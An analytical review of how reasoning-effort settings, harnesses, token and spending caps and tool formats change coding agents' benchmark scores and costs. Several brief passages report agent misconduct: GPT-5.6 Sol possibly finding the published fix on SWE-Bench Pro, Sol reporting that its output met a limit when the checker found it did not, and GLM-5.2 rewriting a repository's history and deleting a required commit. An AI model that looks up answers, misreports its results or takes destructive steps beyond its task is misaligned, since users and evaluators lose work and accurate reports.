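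Weinberger and Hozez wrote eight new tasks that they intended not to be easy, some with a deliberately misleading obvious fix. Both Claude models solved all eight at low effort. Maximum effort multiplied the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 and resulted in one failure. Because these tasks left no room for improvement over low effort, they turned to the 25 hard repairs.

These tests are good evidence that high effort wastes money on easy work. They can't show what it does on hard work.

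### What the extra effort costs

To measure the waste, Sun and colleagues compared the cost of solving tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. The largest increase was 42-fold. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of calls almost doubled to 28.4. Input tokens accounted for 43 cents of the 97-cent increase. On DeepSWE, input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost for every model and effort level.

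For a user who sits and waits, the time can cost more than the tokens. Counting that time at the average US hourly wage of $33.54 raises the cost from $1.24 to $4.62. The wait costs less if the user does other work in the meantime.

Comparing effort levels only on tasks that every level solves leaves out the tasks where more effort might help, and users don't know beforehand which kind of task they have. A fairer comparison is between higher effort and other ways to spend the same money, such as more attempts at a lower level or a better model.

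Luna would solve far fewer DeepSWE tasks with repeated low-effort attempts than with a single run at xhigh for the same money. A run cost about 1.5 cents at low effort and about 30 cents at xhigh, so one xhigh run cost as much as 20 low-effort runs. Luna solved about 56% of the tasks in a single run at xhigh, but only five of the 113 tasks in four low-effort runs per task. Even if every task were equally likely to be solved on each further attempt, 20 low-effort runs per task would solve only about a fifth of them.

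On the hard repairs, an Opus 5 run at xhigh effort cost about as much as four and a half runs at low effort and was no more likely to succeed. The money would be better spent on repeated attempts at low effort, at least if someone can tell which attempt is right.

The Rails tickets show the value of a better model. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort solved 35% for $150, more than Opus 5 solved at max effort for $902. Raising effort can still be good value on a cheap model, even when it isn't on an expensive one. Luna at max came within three runs of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at max, for about a fortieth of Fable's price.

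Cost limits can also distort scores. The $5 cap on SWE-Bench Pro runs penalizes expensive models most at their highest effort level. If the spending that Sun and colleagues recorded covers both versions of the benchmark, the average run cost $2.38 with Sonnet 5, $2.60 with Sol and $3.05 with GLM-5.2, but less than a dollar with each of the other five models. On the corrected tasks, the three expensive models did no better at their highest effort level than at their lowest reasoning level, while the other five each solved four to thirteen more tasks.

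This pattern was noticed after the fact in eight models, and the cap may not have caused it. Sol and Sonnet 5 did best at xhigh in the original version, which had the same cap, although in that version they could save work by finding the published fix. Still, readers would need to know how many runs failed because of the cap before taking the flat scores of these three models as a limit on the value of reasoning.

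### Retrying at high effort only after a failure

When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick an effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. Choosing the level for each task would be useful if high effort helps on some hard tasks but is wasted on easy ones.

Another option is to start every task at the lowest reasoning level and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering and calculated its results from existing runs. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro was 15.5%, including the cost of both attempts. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks. Sol rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less, and Kimi K3 rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and cost 30.5% less. Four models cost more, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 88%.

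The higher solve rates overstate the benefit of laddering, because a model gets two attempts with laddering and only one in the comparison. A task counts as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run solved it, so laddering can't score below the high-effort run alone. This scoring rule guarantees the finding that laddering "matches or improves" success everywhere.

Sun and colleagues addressed this objection with a control on DeepSWE in which every policy had two attempts. The table gives the solve rate and average cost per task.

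| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

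When every strategy gets two attempts, running both at the higher effort level solves the most tasks for every model. This is some of the clearest evidence that effort helps coding agents, because it rests on four runs of each of 113 tasks. Laddering, which starts at low effort and then raises it, scores 3 to 14 points lower but costs 10% to 38% less. Whether the savings justify the lower score depends on the model. Starting at xhigh instead of low costs about 90 cents per additional task solved with Luna and about $127 with Sonnet 5.

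A more serious problem is that laddering needs a reliable check. Laddering retried tasks that the benchmark had graded as failures, but a developer with a new bug has no such grading. Suppose that a model solves 50% of tasks at low effort, that a retry at high effort solves 40% of the remainder, and that high effort alone would solve 65%. With a perfect check, laddering solves 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 70%. If the check accepts half of the wrong patches, only half of the failures get a retry and the rate falls to 60%. In this example, laddering does no better than high effort alone once the check misses a quarter of wrong patches.

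Weinberger and Hozez simulated a more realistic version on their 25 hard repairs, using a rule that raised the effort when it found evidence of difficulty. The rule triggered on about two thirds of the tasks. It did about as well as always using xhigh effort for Sonnet 5, but worse than always using low effort for Opus 5. On their eight easier tasks, the rule seldom triggered because the tests that the agent could see usually passed.

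Raising the effort level step by step is therefore a good policy when a trustworthy test already exists, such as a script that reproduces the bug. If the visible tests are weak, the agent has no reliable signal that a task needed more effort.

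## What agents do differently when they reason more

The effort experiments measure how many tasks an agent solves at each effort level. To learn what the agent did differently, researchers study its trajectories, the records of its runs. They count how often it reads, edits and tests, or have another model judge how it worked. These records can suggest why a score changed but seldom prove it, because an agent also behaves differently when a task is going badly.

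### The overthinking study

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025) is the best-known study of this kind, from a time when reasoning models were still new. It tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in the open-source harness OpenHands. The models included the reasoning models o1, R1 and QwQ and the chat models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3.

The researchers defined overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge to score about 4,000 trajectories from 0, for an agent that always interacts with its environment, to 10, for one that relies entirely on its own reasoning. They did not give the judge information about whether the agent had solved the task. Four experts also scored 20 trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's,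 though 20 is a small sample.

The judge looked for three patterns. Its instructions illustrate each one with an agent that has just received an error message about the indentation on line 10.

- In analysis paralysis, the agent plans at length and makes little progress. It considers several remedies, talks about rewriting the whole class, and gets the same error again.
- In rogue actions, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In the example, it sends two edits in one message.
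- In premature disengagement, the agent stops without checking its work. It announces that the problem is fixed and ends the run, although it never applied the fix.

Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average and chat models 2.2. Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' scores as nearly three times as high, but the ratio of these averages is about 1.6. Each additional point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among chat models.

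### Does overthinking cause failure?

When o1's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its overthinking score fell from 2.77 to 2.43 and the share of issues it solved rose from 21.0% to 29.1%. These results don't support the idea that agents fail because they reason too much. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that more reasoning tokens can reduce overthinking, by which they mean neglecting feedback, something a model can do even if it reasons briefly.

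Reasoning training did not always produce higher overthinking scores. R1 scored about the same as V3, which shares its pretrained model. QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model of the same size, scored 2.31. But three Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate R1 averaged 6.7, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary versions. In both groups, the smaller models overthought more. Small models also tend to solve fewer issues, so differences in general ability could explain part of the link between overthinking and failure.

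The largest change came from adding native function calling, which lets a model return a tool's name and arguments as structured data instead of writing commands as text in a format that the prompt describes. For o1 at high effort, this raised the solve rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut the overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. The solve rate gain of about 19 points is more than twice the gain from raising the effort level.

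Native function calling may have reduced formatting errors, or made the model more likely to issue one command and wait for the result. But it raised o1's multi-turn score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement. In any case, the overthinking score evidently depends on the interface as well as on how the model reasons.

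Failure may also cause overthinking. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug. After two failed edits, it reconsiders the problem at length, tries several edits at once and finally gives up. A judge would find all three patterns in this record, although the difficulty came first. The judge's instructions even describe rogue actions as happening after a setback. Cuadron and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the small models, which seemed to turn to their own reasoning after repeated failures.

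The scale's definition of overthinking also overlaps with failure. An agent that stops without applying a fix gets a high overthinking score and cannot pass the hidden tests. But under the scoring instructions, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets the best possible score, 0, because it waits for the result each time.

A larger study, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had attempted the same 500 tasks. Earlier studies had found that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, but hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, so length itself may not cause the failures. When different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. This doesn't show that longer runs cause success either, since stronger models may simply take more steps.

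How the agents used their steps was more informative. Those that gathered context before editing and spent more of the run on validation succeeded more often. On one Django task, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took almost the same number of actions in the same harness (37 and 36), but only Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task. It reproduced the bug, made one edit to the source code and checked it several times. GPT-4 made edits that produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

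Cuadron and colleagues also used their overthinking score to choose between runs. They ran o1 at low effort several times on each task and kept the run with the lowest score. This raised the solve rate from 21.0% to 27.3% with two runs and 30.3% with three, close to the 29.1% from a single run at high effort. Over the whole benchmark, two low-effort runs per task cost $800 and three cost $1,200, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort run. The low-effort totals are exact multiples of the $400 cost of a single run, so they appear to leave out the cost of the judge.

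The selection compares runs of one model on the same task, so differences in task difficulty or model ability can't explain why the run with the lower overthinking score was more often right. But selection would work even if overthinking were only a symptom of other problems, because a judge that can recognize when a run is going badly can still pick the better one.

### Higher effort usually brings more actions

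Newer models mostly respond to a higher effort level by taking more actions as well as reasoning more. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, measured this on 110 recent Python issues from the SWE-rebench benchmark. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in a simpler harness. The table shows their counts alongside Sun and colleagues' counts for GPT-5.6 Sol and Cognition's for SWE-2.

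| Model | Benchmark | Lower effort | Higher effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-rebench | low: 31.3 actions | xhigh: 54.4 actions | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-rebench | medium: 24.2 actions | xhigh: 43.4 actions | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Bench Pro, tasks solved at every level | low: 14.7 calls | xhigh: 28.4 calls | 1.9 |
| SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 | medium: 53 steps | max: 98 steps | 1.8 |

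The number of steps nearly doubled in each case. Sol may have used some of its extra calls to find the published fix, which agents could look up in that version of the benchmark.

Opus 4.8 took an average of 23 more actions per run at xhigh effort than at low effort, and more than half of them were for exploring the repository and reading files. Exploring and reading rose from 14.4 to 27.1 actions per run, while edits rose from 5.4 to 8.3. The agent ran the project's tests about as often at both levels (4.7 times at low and 5.4 at xhigh), and chance could explain the difference. But it reviewed its own changes after its last edit in 67% of runs at xhigh and only 13% at low effort.

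Little of this looks like aimless activity at the end of a run. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the agent took 6.1 actions after its last successful edit or passing test at low effort, and 5.6 at xhigh. These counts are approximate because a program classified the actions by fixed rules, and its labels matched the consensus of six language models 82% of the time. The study did not examine the models' reasoning.

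SWE-2's behaviour changed in a similar way, according to observations by its developer, Cognition. It is quicker to act at medium effort, while at high and max effort it plans more, explores more of the repository and uses more complex checks. Cognition says this gives it an advantage on complex tasks.

A better model may need fewer steps, and more steps are not better in themselves. Cognition's earlier model, SWE-1.7, averaged 127 steps on the same benchmark, and users complained that it explored too much on simple tasks. In the median run, it made its first real edit at step 48, compared with step 18 for SWE-2 at medium effort, which scored higher overall.

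Agents with nearly the same solve rate can also work very differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of models whose solve rates in the same harness were within one point. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions or test runs. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed that much only 6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved one task in all five runs, but Claude Opus 5 averaged 62 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.

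A step count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the steps were for. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, in discussing how to train coding agents, that fewer steps may mean an agent was efficient or stopped too soon, and more searches may mean it was careful or unfocused.

Whether higher effort leads to more steps also depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 at several effort levels on repository repairs and simulated customer service. In customer service, the model took about as many turns at every level but wrote more in each as effort rose. In repository repairs, it took more turns. A likely reason is that a repository always has another file to read or test to run, while a refund request can require only a limited number of look-ups.

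### More checking with the same result

To look more closely at how agents check their work, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label what agents did and wrote on 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 30 from the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. They counted how often an agent planned a check, ran one, or compared a result with what it expected.

On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest effort level than at their lowest reasoning level, whether they solved the task at both levels or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

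These figures show that agents do a lot of checking that doesn't change the outcome, which is one reason high effort wastes money on easy tasks. But the figures exclude tasks that an agent solved at only one of the two effort levels, including any it solved because of extra checks, so they can't show that checking is useless.

Checking can also miss what the benchmark tests. In the Terminal-Bench task dna-insert, Sol at its highest effort level reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's checker found that it did not. Sol's low-effort run passed. In another task, sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort but also took the extra step of rewriting the repository's history. This removed a commit the checker required, so the run failed, while the run at lower effort passed.

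Models differ in how they do their additional checking. Opus 4.8 mostly reread its own changes, while GPT-5.6 Luna ran the test suite five times as often at max effort on the Rails tickets. Rereading a change can reveal that the agent misunderstood the request, which existing tests often miss, and running the tests can reveal that the change broke something elsewhere.

On repository tasks, the share of Kimi K3's reasoning devoted to checking grew more than any other as effort rose. The model's average success rate across the study's benchmarks rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, with no measurable further gain at max effort. Zeng and colleagues calculated that 81% of the additional tokens at max effort went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and 12% to tasks that changed from failure to success.

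### When reasoning replaces actions

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of the model, instead acted less at high effort on one set of tasks, in a benchmark of teamwork rather than coding. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a small simulated team. In some tasks, the team also needed something that nobody had asked the model to handle. The researchers scored each model only on tasks that it could solve alone with all the facts.

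On these tests of initiative, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 52% of runs at its default setting, the lightest reasoning setting its provider offers, and in 27% at high effort. At high effort, it generated 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It read less of the team's shared files and messages, and its failed runs contained no mention of the problem it was supposed to detect.

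In one of these tasks, the model had to plan a laboratory experiment. It also had an unread email about a freezer that needed a new alarm contact before 16:00, ahead of a long weekend. At the default setting, the model found the email, called the department that sent it and volunteered as the contact. At high effort, it planned the experiment carefully and answered its colleagues' questions, but never opened the email. It failed the task in all three high-effort runs.

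The other five models that Wu and colleagues tested at high effort took the initiative more often than at their default settings, by about 15 points on average, so this behaviour is not typical of high effort. But it clearly shows reasoning replacing the actions that would have revealed a problem. A coding agent could fail in the same way by perfecting the requested edit without looking at the code that depends on it.

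Replacing actions with deliberation can also be harmless. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes several possible actions at each step and a separate model chooses one to run. With five candidates, the average run fell from 46.4 steps to 35.9, while the solve rate stayed almost the same (75.5% and 76.0%). The deliberation seems to have removed actions the agent did not need. The system did not save money, because checking every step cost more than the shorter runs saved.

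In a variant of the same system, the researchers told the agent that another model would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The runs again became shorter, but the solve rate fell to about 70%. The researchers say this happened because coming up with alternatives disrupted the agent's exploration of the repository.

### When actions replace reasoning

An agent without a reasoning phase may compensate by taking more steps, as GPT-5.6 Luna did, and as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did in two of Liu and Han's three harnesses. It can also move its reasoning into the text it writes between actions. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 with reasoning turned off, which is not one of its standard effort levels. On SWE-bench Verified, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its visible messages and tool calls as at low effort. More of this visible text interpreted the results of commands,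 which the model otherwise did largely in its reasoning phase. Averaged over the benchmarks, its success rate was only slightly lower than at low effort, but it used more tokens in total.

Most studies of trajectories only observe what agents do. Zeng and colleagues also intervened, by deleting reasoning from Kimi K3's runs on SWE-bench Verified. After the model wrote its reasoning for a step, a judge marked the parts that repeated known information or added nothing. The researchers deleted those parts and had the model generate its next action from what was left. They also tried deleting all the reasoning.

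| Reasoning deleted | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% of the reasoning) | 89.5% |
| All | 73.0% |

The model scored just as well with two fifths of its reasoning removed, but lost 16 points when it had to act without any. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning directly. It suggests that some of the reasoning improved the agent's actions, and that the length of reasoning is a poor measure of its value. But part of the loss may have occurred because acting without reasoning is unfamiliar to a model that normally reasons. Experiments that switch thinking off have the same problem.

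Earlier reasoning also influences later steps. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues sampled the model's next action 16 times with the reasoning from all previous steps and 16 times with that reasoning deleted. The deletion significantly changed the choice of action on 25% of the steps they tested. Deleting only the parts marked as waste did so on 3%, no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. A plan written early in a run can therefore still guide an edit many steps later if the harness keeps it in the history.

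### Edits that span several files

Suppose again that a function needs a new argument and that four other files call it. The agent can't find those files by reasoning about the one it has open. Higher effort helps if it leads the agent to search for the callers and read them. Exploring and reading were the actions that increased most when Opus 4.8 worked at higher effort. Higher effort can hurt if the agent spends it perfecting the function and never searches. Kimi K3.1 Pro made a similar mistake when it perfected its laboratory plan and missed the email.

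An agent without a reasoning phase can find the callers by trial and error. It changes the function, runs the tests, sees a caller fail and repairs it. This takes more steps and only works for callers that the tests cover. If no test covers the fourth file, the agent gets no signal that it missed a caller there, and would have had to think of searching for callers to find it.

More reading and checking may explain the gains that Weinberger and Hozez found at higher effort for Claude Sonnet 5 on hard repairs it had left incomplete at low effort. Either more reading or a better plan could have prevented the omissions. An experiment could separate the two by keeping effort high but limiting the agent to the number of actions it takes at low effort. If most of the gain remained, it would have come from better reasoning rather than more reading and checking.

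## Harnesses and settings that favour one variant

That experiment would cap the agent's actions, and ordinary harnesses already impose many such limits. They restrict the length of each response, the duration of a run and sometimes its cost. They also differ in the tools they offer and in how much of the model's earlier reasoning they send back to it. The same rules usually apply to every model, but a model that reasons at length reaches some of the limits much more often. A harness can therefore lower one variant's score without changing the other's, and the gap looks like an effect of reasoning.

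### Small differences on average and large ones in some pairings

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
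| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

(Two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs have only 43 and 44 scored tasks.)

Each of the three harnesses did best with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of one another. Switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. Agents also edited nearly the same files after switching harnesses as after a rerun.

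Two pairings of model and harness stood out. On the benchmark's easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% in OpenCode, 8 to 9 points less than in the other two harnesses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the easier ones. The Qwen result is more reliable because it comes from about 445 tasks. The 14-point difference is the largest of 21 on a small set of tasks, so chance has probably inflated it.

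Other studies have reported much larger differences. According to Liu and Han, Yao and colleagues found a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses, and Zheng and colleagues found one of 27.4 points between five. Liu and Han point out that most such figures come from single runs, and that testers did not connect every harness to the benchmark equally well. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links a harness to a benchmark) and 73.4% with a full one.

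Poor adapters are the more convincing of these two explanations. Scores from repeated runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points, so single runs could account for only a small part of a 24-point difference. Liu and Han also chose three mature products, which should differ less than a mixture of polished and improvised harnesses. The results are therefore compatible, since harnesses with good adapters score about the same on average, but one with a poor adapter can lose most of its points.

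When comparing thinking on with thinking off, how each setting works with a particular harness matters more than the average. The same harness can suit one setting better than the other. This seemed to happen with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 11 points lower without thinking in mini-SWE-agent but no lower in the other two harnesses.

### Responses cut off in the middle of reasoning

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably arose because it limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue after reaching the limit. This mainly affects models that reason. In 38 of 447 runs, the model reached the limit while it was still reasoning. The unfinished response was the last step in 34 of these runs, and 32 of those 34 left the repository unchanged. Only 7.9% of the 38 runs passed, compared with 75.9% of the other runs.

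Some of that difference may arise because the model reasons longest on tasks it would fail anyway, but Claude Code's results suggest that this explains only a small part. The same model hit Claude Code's limit in 52 runs. Claude Code nearly always prompted it to continue, and 69% of those runs passed, compared with 79% of the rest. If OpenCode's 34 unfinished runs had also passed 69% of the time, its score would have been about 5 points higher, closing more than half of its deficit.

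Thinking added a similar amount, about five points, to the scores of DeepSeek's V4 models on SWE-bench Verified. With thinking off, a model usually writes a short comment and a command at each step, so it should rarely come near 32,000 tokens. A tester who compared the two modes in a harness with this flaw could find no benefit from thinking even if the reasoning itself added five points.

Liu and Han tried two fixes, and neither clearly worked. They gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to resume a response, then reran 41 tasks that the agent had failed when its response was cut off, twice with the prompt and twice without. The average solve rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it (p = 0.29). But this test was unlikely to show a benefit, because most of the original cutoffs had happened by chance in a single run, and the harness needed the prompt in only about 12 of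 the 82 runs that had it (15%). They also raised the token limit to 131,000 on 73 affected tasks. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests a benefit but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

In mini-SWE-agent, the same model never wrote more than 13,000 tokens in one step. Harnesses can evidently also change how long a model reasons in one step, perhaps through their prompts and tools.

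Sun and colleagues set a similar limit in their effort experiments, allowing 32,000 tokens per call on SWE-Bench Pro but 128,000 in mathematics and science. Agents generally reason in short stretches, so the lower limit may have had no effect. Counting the calls that reached it at the highest effort level would show whether it contributed to the small gains on repository tasks.

### Runs that end early or cost too much

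An agent can also fail by never submitting a patch. nilenso's *Reference Tables* analyses runs on 730 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the SWE-agent harness. It reports that GPT-5 submitted no patch on 107 tasks, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of GPT-5's 107 runs, 53 ended in an unspecified error, 24 when commands timed out, 13 at the limit on total running time, nine when the conversation exceeded the context window and seven in formatting errors. The remaining run has no recorded reason.

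Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.7% of all the tasks and GPT-5 solved 36.3%. Counting only runs that produced a submission, they solved 44.4% and 42.5%, so the gap shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.9. This adjustment is too generous to GPT-5, because its unfinished runs probably include many hard tasks. But a large part of the gap may come from unfinished runs rather than wrong patches, and a leaderboard would not show this because it would list only the two solve rates. Both models can reason, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning.

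A time limit doesn't always lower an agent's score. OpenCode had 96 minutes per task with Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hard tasks, while Claude Code had ten hours. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same ten hours, timeouts fell from 12 to none, but passes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89, because OpenCode had mostly been timing out on tasks it would have failed anyway.

How much a model can do within a time limit also depends on the speed of the provider's servers. On Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues multiplied the standard time limits by three for GLM-5.2 and Inkling, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to allow for the speed of the service that hosted them. They kept each model's limit the same at every effort level. With the standard limits, these models would probably have timed out more often at max effort than at low, which would have made extra reasoning look harmful.

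Spending caps affect scores more directly. Under SWE-Bench Pro's $5 cap, a variant that reasons more can lose credit for some of the tasks it has solved.

Liu and Han measured how much an output cap can matter by applying one to finished runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had solved between 82.7% and 82.9% of the easier tasks in all three harnesses. When they counted every run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the solve rate fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The more the model typically wrote in a harness, the further its solve rate fell. The cap created a gap of about 20 points between harnesses, although the model and its patches were the same. A real cap could have a smaller effect, because a model that knew about it might write less.

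The same amount of money also buys different amounts of work in different harnesses. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a run cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. A score measured under a spending cap is useful to someone with that budget and harness, but it is much weaker evidence of which variant can solve more tasks.

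### Formats and tools from training

OpenAI reports that its open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solves 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the model scores 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent. The chat model Devstral Small 2 drops less, from 68.0% in its developer's own harness to 56.4% on the leaderboard. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b is therefore about 6 points in the developers' tests and 30 points on the leaderboard.

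One possible reason is in the leaderboard's logs, where the model called a tool named apply_patch 860 times although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, argues that the model learned to make these calls in training. To find out which other tools it had learned to call, Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b tasks without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. These included a command for running shell programs and several for browsing a repository.

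OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on its own message format, Harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate channels. Most software that serves the model converts its messages to a more common format, which can garble them. Mavrin built a harness that uses Harmony directly and offers the model the tools it was trained with. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high effort and 53.3% at medium, within 0.3 percentage points of OpenAI's 60.7% and 53.2%.

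This is good evidence that the right harness recovers the published score, but Mavrin changed the format and the tools together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The result is also for the smaller model, while the 26% score is for the larger one. The effort level is unlikely to explain most of the larger model's 36-point gap, since moving from medium to high raised the smaller model's score by only 7 points.

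Those 7 points depend partly on the harness. At high effort, the reasoning often overflowed the context window of about 131,000 tokens. Mavrin retried those runs until the agent finished, while medium effort had no such retries. If the overflowing runs had counted as failures, high effort would have scored lower, and its advantage might have shrunk or disappeared.

GPT-5 had the same trouble with apply_patch. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs, nilenso found that GPT-5 tried to use the missing command in 968 steps across 291 tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. Another 1,125 of GPT-5's steps failed because a stray closing brace from the tool-call format ended up in the shell command. About 20% of all GPT-5's steps failed, compared with 5% for Sonnet 4.5, and more than 90% of GPT-5's failures involved tool calls. An agent can usually recover from a failed call, but the failure still uses up a step. The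 19 points that o1 gained from native function calling are also consistent with tool-call problems lowering scores.

An unfamiliar format can lower a chat model's score too, as it may have for Devstral Small 2. A reasoning model's score can also drop if the harness or server mishandles its reasoning text.

### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

At each step, a harness can send a model's earlier reasoning back to it or omit that reasoning. Omitting it mainly affects reasoning models, because a non-reasoning model's plans are in its visible messages, which normally stay in the history.

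*SWE-AGILE* reports that Qwen3-8B solved 12.42% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when it could see all its earlier reasoning and 15.83% when it could see none. The average number of steps fell from 26 to 16. Each score is an average of two runs, and two such averages for the same agent would usually differ by less than about 3 points. The benefit of dropping the earlier reasoning is therefore probably real, but only just distinguishable from chance.

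The result may not apply to larger models. The researchers suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model had trouble finding relevant details in a long history, and that Qwen3's training may also have contributed. At roughly 1,000 reasoning tokens per step, 26 steps of reasoning would take up about two fifths of the 65,536-token history limit.

MiniMax, the developer of M2, instead recommends keeping the whole history, including the reasoning. M2 has a context window of 204,800 tokens. Evidence from Kimi K3 also favours keeping the reasoning, since deleting earlier reasoning changed the model's next action on a quarter of the steps tested. Whether old reasoning helps probably depends on the size of the model's context window and whether its developer trained it with the reasoning kept.

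As a middle course, *SWE-AGILE* proposes an agent that keeps the full reasoning from the last two to five steps and a short summary of each older one. After being trained to work this way, the agent wrote about 820 reasoning tokens per step, compared with 1,075 for the untrained model with its earlier reasoning dropped. Its solve rate rose to 24.05%, but the training also taught it to reason better about repository tasks, so the gain can't be attributed solely to how it keeps earlier reasoning.

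A harness that cannot shorten the history can overflow the model's context window. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent did so on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. This probably lowered its score only a little, because the other two harnesses also failed eight of those 11 tasks.

### Settings that change nothing

A harness's limits and formats can create a score gap between two variants. If the setting meant to distinguish the variants has no effect, a real gap can be hidden because both runs test the same model configuration.

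In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write and repair programs for simulated robots, for example to hang a wrench on a hook or insert a USB-C plug. They ran Claude Opus 5 with thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model wrote a median of 420 reasoning tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one, a difference of only 9%, because it rarely came close to either limit.

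Before any feedback, the agent with the smaller budget still succeeded more often, 57% of the time against 41% for the agent with the larger budget. After two rounds of feedback the order had reversed, with 74% for the smaller budget and 81% for the larger. Chen and colleagues checked the token counts and treated the settings as samples of the same model. Without that check, a reader might have concluded from the labels that reasoning harms first drafts and helps repairs.

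The researchers' xhigh setting was also uncertain because they left the effort level to the Claude Code configuration on each machine, and some machines kept no record of it. Only 64% of the sessions labelled xhigh have logs showing that effort level.

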